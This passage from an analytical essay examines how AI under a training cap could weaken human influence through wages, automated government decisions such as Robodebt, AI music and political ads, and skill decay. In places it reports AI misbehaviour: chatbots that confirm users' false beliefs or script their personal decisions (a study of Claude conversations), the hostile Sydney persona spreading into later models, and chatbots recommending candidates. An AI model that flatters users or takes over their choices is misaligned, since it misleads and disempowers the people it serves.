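| 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 | No amount is enough |

The actual wage would lie somewhere between the two wage columns. In the 44% case, pay could roughly halve if firms automated quickly, or more than double if the economy had time to build almost four times as many machines. How quickly firms worked through the backlog would therefore matter as much as the amount of work in it. These figures are not forecasts, because the model assumes that machines do every automated task exactly as well as people and that anyone can move to any remaining human task.

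Korinek and Suh also consider the case where a newly automated task needs its own equipment, such as AI chips. At first there are too few chips to replace everyone, so people keep doing the task, but their wages fall as companies install more. Once machines have replaced everyone at that task, further investment raises wages again. A limit on chip production like the one in MIRI's agreement would slow the fall in wages but also delay the recovery.

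Slower automation can raise wages, but it reduces output. In the 20-year scenario, a government that starts holding back automation in year 14 can keep wages growing indefinitely, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. In this model, a complete freeze is therefore worse for wages than automating at that rate, but much better than full automation.

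### How people could become less necessary

Firms can also redesign work so that it no longer needs the human step. An insurer that can't automate inspections could sell a flood policy that pays £5,000 whenever the nearest river gauge passes a certain height, so nobody would have to assess the damage. The payment might not match a customer's losses, but many customers might accept that if the policy cost much less. Jones and Tonetti assume that each task in their model has always been necessary, and this permanent list of tasks leaves little room for such redesign.

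High pay at a bottleneck task also gives firms a reason to get rid of it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damage to a single weak link can be very costly. People who do the only human step in a process could therefore gain a lot of power by threatening to stop work. A firm would then save more by redesigning the process to remove that step, and a training cap lasting decades would give it plenty of time to try. Redesign is harder where the human step is most of what the customer wants. Jones and Tonetti expect that for several decades people will keep tasks such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom.

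The remaining tasks may also employ few people. An insurer with 100 handlers that automates 44% of their hours needs only 56 of them to settle the same number of claims, and making claims cheaper to settle won't cause more household floods. The 56 are as necessary as before, but the other 44 have to find work elsewhere. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. As automation advances, a shrinking group of the most capable workers earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine instead. A cap would stop this process partway but would not bring back the jobs already lost.

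Displaced office workers may still be needed in other kinds of work. In every scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, employment shifts from cognitive occupations to other occupations. Wages in cognitive occupations grow more slowly than they would without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster. A claims handler who retrains as a nursing aide might be just as necessary to the economy, but her former employer would no longer depend on her.

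People can also keep their jobs while labour's share of income falls. In the 44% case in the table, everyone still works, but the labour share drops from 66% to 27% if the stock of machines hasn't grown. It recovers to 59% once investment has caught up. Until then, most income would go to the owners of machines, and firms would have more reason to produce what those owners want.

### What has happened to the labour share

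The American labour share is already at a record low of 52.8% on the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure. Main Street Independent reports that, on the Commerce Department's lower figures, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) adds that corporate profits reached a record share in the third quarter.

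Labor's share of US national income began falling more than 20 years before ChatGPT, and most of the decline came before current AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started falling in 2001.

The share has fallen faster recently. Quarterly changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series add up to a drop of about 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of about 0.3 to 0.5 points a year since 2001. One year is too short to establish a new trend, since the share rose in the last quarter of 2025.

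Rising prices explain much of the recent fall in the labour share, which is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7% and productivity at 1.4%, so labour costs per unit rose by 1.3% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The business-sector labour share fell at an annual rate of 4.9%, and it fell only because prices rose faster than unit labour costs. Even if AI caused all of the productivity growth, that would explain less than a third of the fall. AI could also have held down pay or raised profits, but these figures don't isolate those effects.

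Job losses are too small to explain much of the fall either. Goldman Sachs estimates that a net 11,000 jobs are lost to AI each month, or 132,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of American jobs. Even if all the pay from those jobs had gone to profits, the labour share would have fallen by only about 0.05 percentage points. AI has therefore probably had little effect on the labour share so far, though no study cited here measures that effect directly.

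The labour share would be more informative under a cap. If the weak-link argument is right, the share should stop falling and eventually recover as investment catches up with the permitted models. If it kept falling for many years after the models had stopped improving, firms would probably be finding ways to do without the human step, although weaker unions or globalisation could also cause the decline.

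## Handing over decisions in companies and public administration

People can keep their jobs and still lose the decisions they used to make. A claims handler might keep inspecting flooded kitchens for years after a model has started setting the payments. Employment and wages would barely change, so labour statistics would mostly not show the handover. Such a handover doesn't require a very capable model either. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people using a system that did little more than divide their yearly income into fortnightly amounts.

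### How a decision passes to a machine

Institutions often hand over a decision in steps. At the insurer, the handler might at first read each claim, look at the model's estimate and set the payment herself. Later the computer fills in the model's figure by default, and she has to explain any change. Then the firm gives her so many claims that she can only glance at each one before approving it. Finally, the system pays claims without her review.

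| Step | Who decides | Evidence that an institution has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person who has seen the AI's opinion | Staff write their own reasons and often disagree with the AI |
| Default recommendation | A person, who must take an extra step to disagree | Staff have to justify changes but not acceptances |
| Hurried approval | A person on paper, the AI in most cases | Staff spend seconds on each case and approve obvious mistakes |
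| Action without review | The AI | Nobody opened the case before the decision took effect |

The firm can use the same model at every step. Only the handler's workload, the form on her screen and the firm's rules have to change, and a training cap does not affect any of these.

Hurried approval is the hardest step to recognise from outside. A handler who reviews 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. If she changes only 1% of them, she may be approving the rest without checking, or the model may be very good. An audit could show which. If it found that the model was wrong on 5% of claims, her review would be catching at most a fifth of the mistakes. The firm could also add known errors to her queue and count how many she catches.

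Official policies are weaker evidence. APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*, a page that uses Claude Opus 5.5 to follow changes in one Australian regulator's AI statement, describes a policy that keeps AI at the advice step. In September 2026 the regulator committed to having staff verify AI outputs and to not letting AI tools make decisions without human intervention. But in March it had disclosed that it uses AI models of regulatory risk. If those models influence which care providers its staff investigate, AI affects the outcome before any official has a decision to make.

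### Decisions inside companies

Competition gives companies a reason to keep moving through these steps, but in early 2025 Kulveit and colleagues thought the shift had hardly begun. Algorithms handled some product recommendations, trading and logistics, but people still made most of the decisions that guide the economy.

Hiring and lending have handed over more of their decisions to automated systems than most fields. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) describes such systems as very common, and its examples include software that analyses job applications before anyone sees them and credit scores that determine who gets a loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a model picks 20, and a manager reads those 20 applications and hires one person. The manager could truthfully say that a human made the hiring decision, but the model alone rejected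 980 of the 999 unsuccessful applicants.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice. A lender finds out which borrowers fail to repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model could therefore reject good customers for years without anyone at the bank seeing a problem.

Pricing is hard to supervise because there are so many prices. A shop that reprices 10,000 products a day would need about 167 hours of staff time daily to check each price for one minute. Managers can realistically only set limits, such as a maximum increase, and let the software choose within them. Managers still decide most of what matters when the limits are tight, but they leave more of the choice to the software as the limits widen.

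A company can require a person to approve purchases above a certain amount. Suppose an AI agent places 950 orders of £100 without asking anyone, and human buyers approve 50 orders of £20,000. The agent makes 95% of the purchasing decisions but controls less than 9% of the money, so a count of decisions would greatly exaggerate its influence.

Surveys of AI adoption provide little evidence of how much decision-making has been handed over to AI. Most American firms that use AI say they use it only to help people with their tasks, but that could include making recommendations that a hurried manager always accepts. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. Those figures would be much more useful than adoption rates for measuring this handover.

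Consumers can also hand over decisions, using personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which spend money or send messages for their users. A user who confirms every purchase is still deciding, though perhaps hastily, but one who gives an agent £300 a month for groceries has handed over the choice of shops and brands. If agents made most of these choices, food companies would have a reason to appeal to agents instead of shoppers. This is probably the easiest handover to reverse, though, because a user who dislikes a purchase can change the agent's instructions the same day.

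### Why states have needed their people

Government officials can protect citizens from bad decisions as well as carry decisions out. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use judgement when they apply a law, and that even totalitarian states need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. An official might, for example, excuse a late form because the claimant's husband had just died, while software will apply the deadline unless someone has written in an exception.

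States also depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI systems generated most taxable income, a government would lose less by letting schools decline or ignoring its voters.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and it has remained one. Countries that already have strong courts and elections might cope with AI income as well as Norway coped with oil. But Norway still needs nurses, teachers and builders, so its experience is a poor guide to a state that needs hardly any workers.

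A similar argument applies to rivalry between countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that wealth and population used to determine a country's influence, but that AI agents effectively turn capital into labour. Power would then depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Under a training cap, countries with access to the same permitted models would differ mainly in their number of chips, and a government might well prefer to fund data centres over universities.

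Permitted models would probably reduce governments' reliance on taxes from workers much less than oil does. If a government taxed all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that came from work would equal labour's share of national income. In Korinek and Suh's model, rapid but partial automation cuts labour's share sharply at first, but most of it returns once investment catches up. The government would still need working taxpayers in the long run, although it could do a lot of damage while labour's share was low.

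Existing models would also only partly reduce a government's need for security forces. They could presumably read intercepted messages and sort surveillance reports, so a government could watch more people with fewer officers. Arresting a crowd of protesters would still require officers, who might refuse. Officials' discretion is easier to remove than a government's dependence on taxes or its need for police, because deciding on a benefit already consists mostly of applying rules to records.

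### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt debt-collection scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) described how it worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving compensation for its victims. The system took a welfare recipient's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't supply enough information was treated as owing the government money.

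Spreading income evenly misstates fortnightly income for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the six months she worked and nothing in the six months she claimed benefits. The system would assume she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights when she correctly reported nothing. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a rate chosen for illustration), she would get a bill for A$6,500 that she didn't owe.

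A human investigator could have spotted this by looking at her file or calling her employer. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people during the scheme's online phase, as quoted by Murray and colleagues. Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, often with old payslips they no longer had.

Australia's Robodebt scheme could hardly have run at the size it did with proper checks. At its peak in 2017, the government was issuing 20,000 debt notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, a page on the scandal by the Australian Greens, a political party. Spending one hour on each notice would have taken about 500 full-time officials.

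The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each on average. It collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Beach notes many documented deaths connected to the debts.

Several safeguards failed to stop the scheme before one succeeded. In late 2014 government lawyers raised concerns that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by leaving out any mention of averaging and falsely stating that the way officials assessed income would not change. A review tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's banking regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme going for almost three more years.

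It backed down in November 2019, the same month victims started a class action. They won a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

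Ministers expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million, and The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Robodebt is strong evidence that an institution willing to accept a great many mistakes can remove human discretion with very weak software. It is much weaker evidence of people losing power to machines, because ministers and senior officials chose the averaging rule and the computer only applied it. The investigators who used to examine each case lost their discretion to the people who designed the scheme.

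### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people applied a harsh rule with much the same effect. The authorities wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters over minor paperwork mistakes and ordered them to repay large sums of childcare benefit, as I-CONnect's *The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice* recounts. The tax office's all-or-nothing approach to repayment caused much of the harm, though discussions of the scandal often focus on the software it used to pick out suspicious claims. In Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the public administration professor Bert Marseille describes the approach as making someone repay €10,000 because they couldn't justify €10.

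Marseille added that the law did not oblige the tax office to do this, and that the courts, including the Council of State, approved it anyway. Officials and judges had the discretion to stop it but for years did not. This weakens the idea that human officials keep a state responsive to its people, since officials who always follow the rule don't protect anyone. It also means that a law requiring a human to approve every AI decision could achieve very little.

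The scandal eventually brought down Mark Rutte's government in January 2021, although he went on to lead the next one. Parliament asked the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts, what had gone wrong. In the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), the commission called the failings "serious and systemic" and said they involved all branches of government, but that the mechanisms of the rule of law did work in the end. A Dutch government commission was less reassuring, finding the rule of law in a "state of neglect", according to Dutch News' *Too many people are not being protected by the law, report says* (2024).

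### Australia's newer systems

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to experts, and that the Australian Government consider creating a body to audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but said only that it would consider a legal framework and an audit agency. In its formal response, the government spoke of putting humans "back at the centre of human services".

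Within a year of the inquiry's report, the same government decided to stop human assessors from overriding an algorithm in aged care. It made the decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to a Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The change took effect in November 2025. An assessor still interviews the older person and enters the answers, but the Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much home care the government will fund.

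The independent member of parliament Kate Chaney explains in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026) that even a tribunal can only order a new assessment and have the system decide again. She adds that the agency responsible for disability support is planning a similar system. These assessors may have the time and knowledge to see that a result is wrong, but unlike a hurried claims handler, they have no authority to change it.

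*Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it is neither an AI agent nor a language model. It is also less clear than with Robodebt how much harm the tool has done. Requests for review have risen nearly sixfold, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, but publicity could account for some of the increase. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct. The health department argues that a standard method shares limited money more consistently. It may be right, since two assessors can easily disagree about the same person.

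The Ombudsman nevertheless concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably and not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and recommended a law that would let officials replace its decisions with their own. Although people had written every rule in the system, outsiders could not tell how it reached its results. The department published information about part of the algorithm that same month.

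Politicians have reacted much faster than they did to Robodebt. By early July 2026, eight months after the change, the Senate had passed a bill to restore human override, which only the governing Labor party opposed. The minister claimed the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and make people wait about five months longer for care, claims that Egan calls unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). The minister promised a narrower remedy that would let officials refer difficult cases to the head of the department. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. A Senate committee has since called for a full override in law, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

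However, changing the law may not be enough. In 2022 the Australian parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off job seekers' payments. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the agencies didn't update their mostly automated system, which went on stopping payments incorrectly for more than two years. The software left no point at which officials could use their new discretion.

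### What would change with a capable model

A training cap would not have prevented any of these schemes. The main obstacle to removing officials' discretion was how many errors a government would tolerate. Permitted models would make this less of an obstacle because they make fewer obvious mistakes than a formula that divides income by 26. An agent could read the student's payslips, notice that she had worked for only half the year and cancel the debt. Claimants might be better off than under Robodebt, but the agent would also decide whose explanation to believe, which the averaging formula never did.

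Those choices would be harder to challenge in court. Lawyers could compare Robodebt's averaging rule with the law and show that every debt based on it was invalid. If a model weighed each person's circumstances separately, there might be no single rule to strike down, and victims would have to prove a pattern across thousands of cases. Murray and colleagues note that systems that learn from data behave far less predictably than those programmed by hand. A cap could help a little if an agency kept using the same model for years, because investigators could then rerun old cases, changing one detail at a time to find out what had affected the decisions.

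An institution also needs people who can take the work back from AI agents. Australia could restore the override in aged care fairly quickly because assessors still visit older people, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion. An agency that had replaced its assessors with agents would first have to recruit and train new ones while people waited for care. Fewer former assessors would be available to teach them the longer a cap lasted.

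The record of reversals probably makes institutions look better at correcting unjust systems than they are, because a system that nobody exposes never becomes a scandal. Robodebt's victims received letters demanding money, could sue in court, and had a government that needed votes. A job applicant rejected by a model usually gets no explanation and may never find out that no person read the application.

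## AI in the making and choosing of culture

Culture shapes what people want and believe, and therefore how they vote, what they buy and which decisions they think a human rather than an AI should make. AI already makes about half of the new music on one large streaming service, but people spend very little time listening to it. Chatbots may have more influence, because people go to them for advice.

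### How ideas have depended on people

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, as beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat ideas as competing for people to carry them. An idea spreads only if it appeals to people, perhaps because it is useful, like a recipe, or because it exploits a weakness, like a rumour. It lasts only if it also leaves its carriers able to pass it on. The Cathars' rejection of sex, for example, made their beliefs harder to sustain because followers who practised it had no children to teach.

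This safeguard is weak and slow, and it has allowed much cruelty. But it limits how much harm an idea can do, because an idea that needs people to spread it can't survive without them. AI could remove that limit by making new versions of an idea, choosing which ones to pass on and persuading people to accept them. Today, for example, a conspiracy theory needs believers to embellish and repost it, and it weakens if they lose interest or their lives fall apart. A network of AI accounts could keep circulating new versions even after those believers stopped.

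Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved like a volatile and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some other companies' models now start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, even though developers try to prevent it. The harm has been small, and people did most of the spreading. A training cap would interrupt this loop for existing models, because they would be trained on little new text. But they could still read new text through web search, and new models below the cap could still learn from it.

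### Making music and finding listeners

Deezer, a French streaming service, has used software to detect AI-generated music since the start of 2025. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In a typical fraud, someone uploads tracks and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If the fraudulent share is still 85%, real listening to AI music is only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

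The detector seems accurate enough for these figures to be roughly right. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human tracks. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 9 human ones. Deezer sells the detector, so it benefits from reporting high accuracy, but the real error rates would have to be many times higher to change the result much.

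Comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of streams exaggerates the gap, because people mostly listen to older music. If tracks from the past year get 20% of all streams, AI's 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams would be about 0.8% to 2.3% of listening to new music, which is still far below half.

AI music has also mostly added to human music rather than replaced it. In late 2025, Deezer (2025) was receiving about 50,000 AI tracks a day, 34% of the total, which leaves about 97,000 from people. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports 75,000 AI tracks a day for April, which leaves about 95,000 from people. Musicians were therefore uploading almost as much as before, but their work made up a smaller share of new uploads. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar in many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate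 art and reach more people than before but remain marginal in the countries around them.

People may be listening to so little AI music because they don't like it or because Deezer hides it. Deezer gives the second explanation, since it leaves AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. Listeners can't easily avoid AI music by ear. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. Random guessing would sort all three correctly at least one time in eight, so many people must have mistaken the AI songs for human ones.

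Many listeners dislike the idea of AI music, though. In the same survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter it out. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that interest in AI music fell between May and November in a survey by the data company Luminate, although about a third of people were indifferent.

AI music can reach many more listeners on a service that doesn't label it. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) describes the Velvet Sundown, a band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and soon had more than 850,000 monthly listeners. A self-described creator of the band revealed in July that it was entirely AI-generated. One band is weak evidence, and the publicity probably attracted some of the audience. But the case suggests that a streaming service's rules matter at least as much as the quality of the music.

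Articles are harder to count than songs. They appear on a huge number of websites, no single company knows how many people read each one, and an editor may rewrite half of an AI draft. Detection errors can also badly distort estimates of AI's share. Suppose AI writes 10% of articles, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human articles. The estimated AI share would be 13.5%, and people would have written a third of the flagged articles. A high AI share also would not show that anyone read the articles.

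### Advertisements and advice in an election

AI can make political advertisements cheaper to produce while leaving the cost of reaching people almost unchanged. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That ratio puts the 2024 total under about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

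*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an October analysis by the Wesleyan Media Project that counted 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI. The $137 million averages about $620,000 per advertisement. AI may save a campaign the cost of actors and a film crew, but the campaign still has to pay to show the advertisement to voters. People also chose the message and the audience, so campaigns delegated much less to AI than the total suggests. The spending figures don't show how many votes the advertisements changed.

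Voters often couldn't know that AI was involved. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026) blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

Millions of Americans were also turning to AI for election information before the midterms, McQue (2026) reports for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on common questions about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could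 have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

If, hypothetically, 20% of adults had each asked one such question, about 1.2% of all adults would have received an answer that could mislead them. That could matter in a close race, but companies can correct a wrong deadline, and older sources of information make mistakes too. McQue also reports that chatbots recommended candidates, which matters more for human influence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that four of the five chatbots NPR tried listed candidates to vote for when pushed. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

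A voter who copies such a list still votes but has handed over the choice. Relatives and newspapers also tell people how to vote, but there are many of them and they disagree. If 5% of voters followed one chatbot, any bias in its answers could push all of them in the same direction. None of these studies measured how many people followed the advice.

Chatbots also select which writing their users come across. The 151,872 answers in Gardner's report contained about 1.57 million citations, or about ten per answer. Local and regional news made up 17% of the citations, national news 10.8%, social media 6% and campaign websites 4.6%. In October the AI services sharply reduced their use of social media, and then cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. A handful of companies can therefore quickly change the sources behind the answers millions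 of people get, without needing a stronger model.

The sources cited and the chance of getting an answer also depended on how people asked. When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, and local news rose to 31%. Questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

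### Influence in private conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of Kulveit's co-authors worked on it with researchers from Anthropic. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that Claude might encourage false beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions and actions, for example by scripting every message to a partner.

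Severe cases were rare. The most common risk in the study, encouraging false beliefs, was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 severe cases a day. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three risks made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, but less than 1% of those on software development.

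Claude mostly agreed too readily with what people already believed and seldom invented falsehoods. In some conversations, it agreed with users who believed that relatives or government agents were persecuting them. In others, it told people that their partner was abusive and they should leave. Users usually asked for these judgements and rarely objected to them.

Users also gave a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Ratings were still above average when users showed signs of having acted on a false belief, which suggests they hadn't noticed the problem. Ratings were well below average when users had followed Claude's advice against their own values, often because they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

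Commercial pressure could therefore make the problem worse, because a company that trains a chatbot to please its users may reward disempowering answers. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on how often answers were disempowering.

These rates describe risks. Confirmed cases were even rarer, with users showing signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. But the AI's ratings are imprecise: more than 95% were within one level of a human's, a measure that would count rating a mild case as moderate as agreement. The study also didn't compare these conversations with advice from friends or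 online forums, which give plenty of bad advice about relationships.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, risky conversations became more common among those that users had rated. The increase began around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and users were also revealing more personal difficulties, so it is unclear whether better models caused the increase.

### What a training cap would leave in place

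A lack of capability doesn't seem to be the main limit on AI's role in songs and campaign advertisements. The tools of 2025 could already produce songs that most people couldn't identify as AI-generated, at almost no cost. The table lists other limits on AI's cultural reach and shows how a training cap would affect them.

| What limits AI's reach | Who controls it | Effect of a training cap |
|---|---|---|
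| People's preference for human work | Audiences | None |
| Rules on what to recommend | Platforms | None |
| Labels and disclosure rules | Platforms and legislators | None, though detectors might stay accurate for longer |
| The price of advertising | Media companies and advertisers | None |
| The quality of AI's work | Developers | Slower improvement |

Quality could matter more than the music survey suggests. People may fail to recognise an AI song and still not want to hear it again, and stronger models might write songs that people seek out or make arguments that are much harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will search for the messages that best exploit people's weaknesses. A cap would probably prevent some of this. But a campaign could already have a model write a thousand versions of an advertisement and keep the one that got the most clicks. That search depends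 mainly on data about how people react, which a cap wouldn't restrict.

The cap might not stop AI music from improving. Music generators probably take far less computing to train than the largest language models, so developers could keep building better ones below 10^24 FLOP. Developers could also keep adjusting existing chatbots to win more approval from users, or to flatter them less, since small post-training runs would need no permission.

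A cap could still help by giving people time to adapt. Societies have slowly learned to deal with spam and social media addiction, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will produce new problems faster than people can learn to recognise them. Slower progress would make that less likely. Deezer's detector relies on traces specific to each music generator, so it would also be easier to keep up to date if new generators appeared less often.

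Platforms could use the time under a training cap to bring AI-made work to more people. A streaming service that made its own AI music could avoid paying royalties to outside musicians, and the cap would not stop it from recommending that music first.

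## Whether partial delegation is enough to disempower people

Suppose institutions use permitted models wherever it is profitable. Insurers settle most claims without a human handler, agencies decide most benefit applications with models, and chatbots answer most questions about politics. People still own the companies, vote, repair power lines and serve in the police. Whether they have lost their influence depends on whether they could change these arrangements and what they would lose by trying.

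Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, delegation is only the first step towards permanent disempowerment. People who can still overrule a system, replace it or change the law are not permanently disempowered, and even a very high rate of delegation is weak evidence that they will be.

### Why firms and states find it hard to hold back

If handling claims takes up 10% of each premium and a model halves that cost, an insurer that uses the model can charge 5% less. A rival that keeps its human handlers will lose customers who compare prices. As it shrinks, people decide a smaller share of all claims, even though the rival never delegated any.

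Returning delegated work to people is also difficult. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models mathematically how organisations divide up work. In the model, once an AI agent costs less than a person, counting the risk of mistakes, a firm that minimises costs never returns to the person unless another condition changes, such as regulation, the risk from AI or people's skills. This result assumes that switching costs nothing. In practice, going back would get more expensive as the firm lost its staff.

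Suppose an insurer's human handlers cost £40 per claim and a model costs £15, including the expected cost of its mistakes. A government could make the insurer prefer people by charging it just over £25 for every claim that AI settles. But if the insurer has already dismissed its handlers, and rebuilding the team would cost £1 million spread over 100,000 claims, using people costs another £10 per claim. The government could still reverse the change, but the charge would have to exceed £35.

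Armies face similar pressure, because officers who take an hour to check a target may lose to an enemy that takes seconds. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring whether AI recommendations set the pace and limit the options so much that human review becomes a formality. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already ceded authority.

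A cap would eventually weaken the pressure on firms to delegate more work to AI. Competition rewards an insurer for delegating only while doing so saves money or improves the service. If a model handles disputed flood claims badly, an insurer that gives it those claims will lose money and customers. Without a cap, stronger models keep adding to the work that is worth delegating. Under a cap, that range would grow more slowly, as software improved and prices fell, and people would probably keep doing some of the work for a long time.

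### How skills decay

Delegation could also become hard to reverse because people forget how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects evidence from several fields. After experienced doctors used AI for 12 weeks to help find precancerous growths in the bowel, their detection rate without it was 21% lower. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others in exams without it, but a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such loss.

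Park and colleagues turn this into a model of human skill *H*, measured from 0 to 1, and the share of work people delegate, *D*:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first term describes learning, which comes only from the work people still do. The second term describes forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small ability to learn from scratch. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and when others are delegating too.

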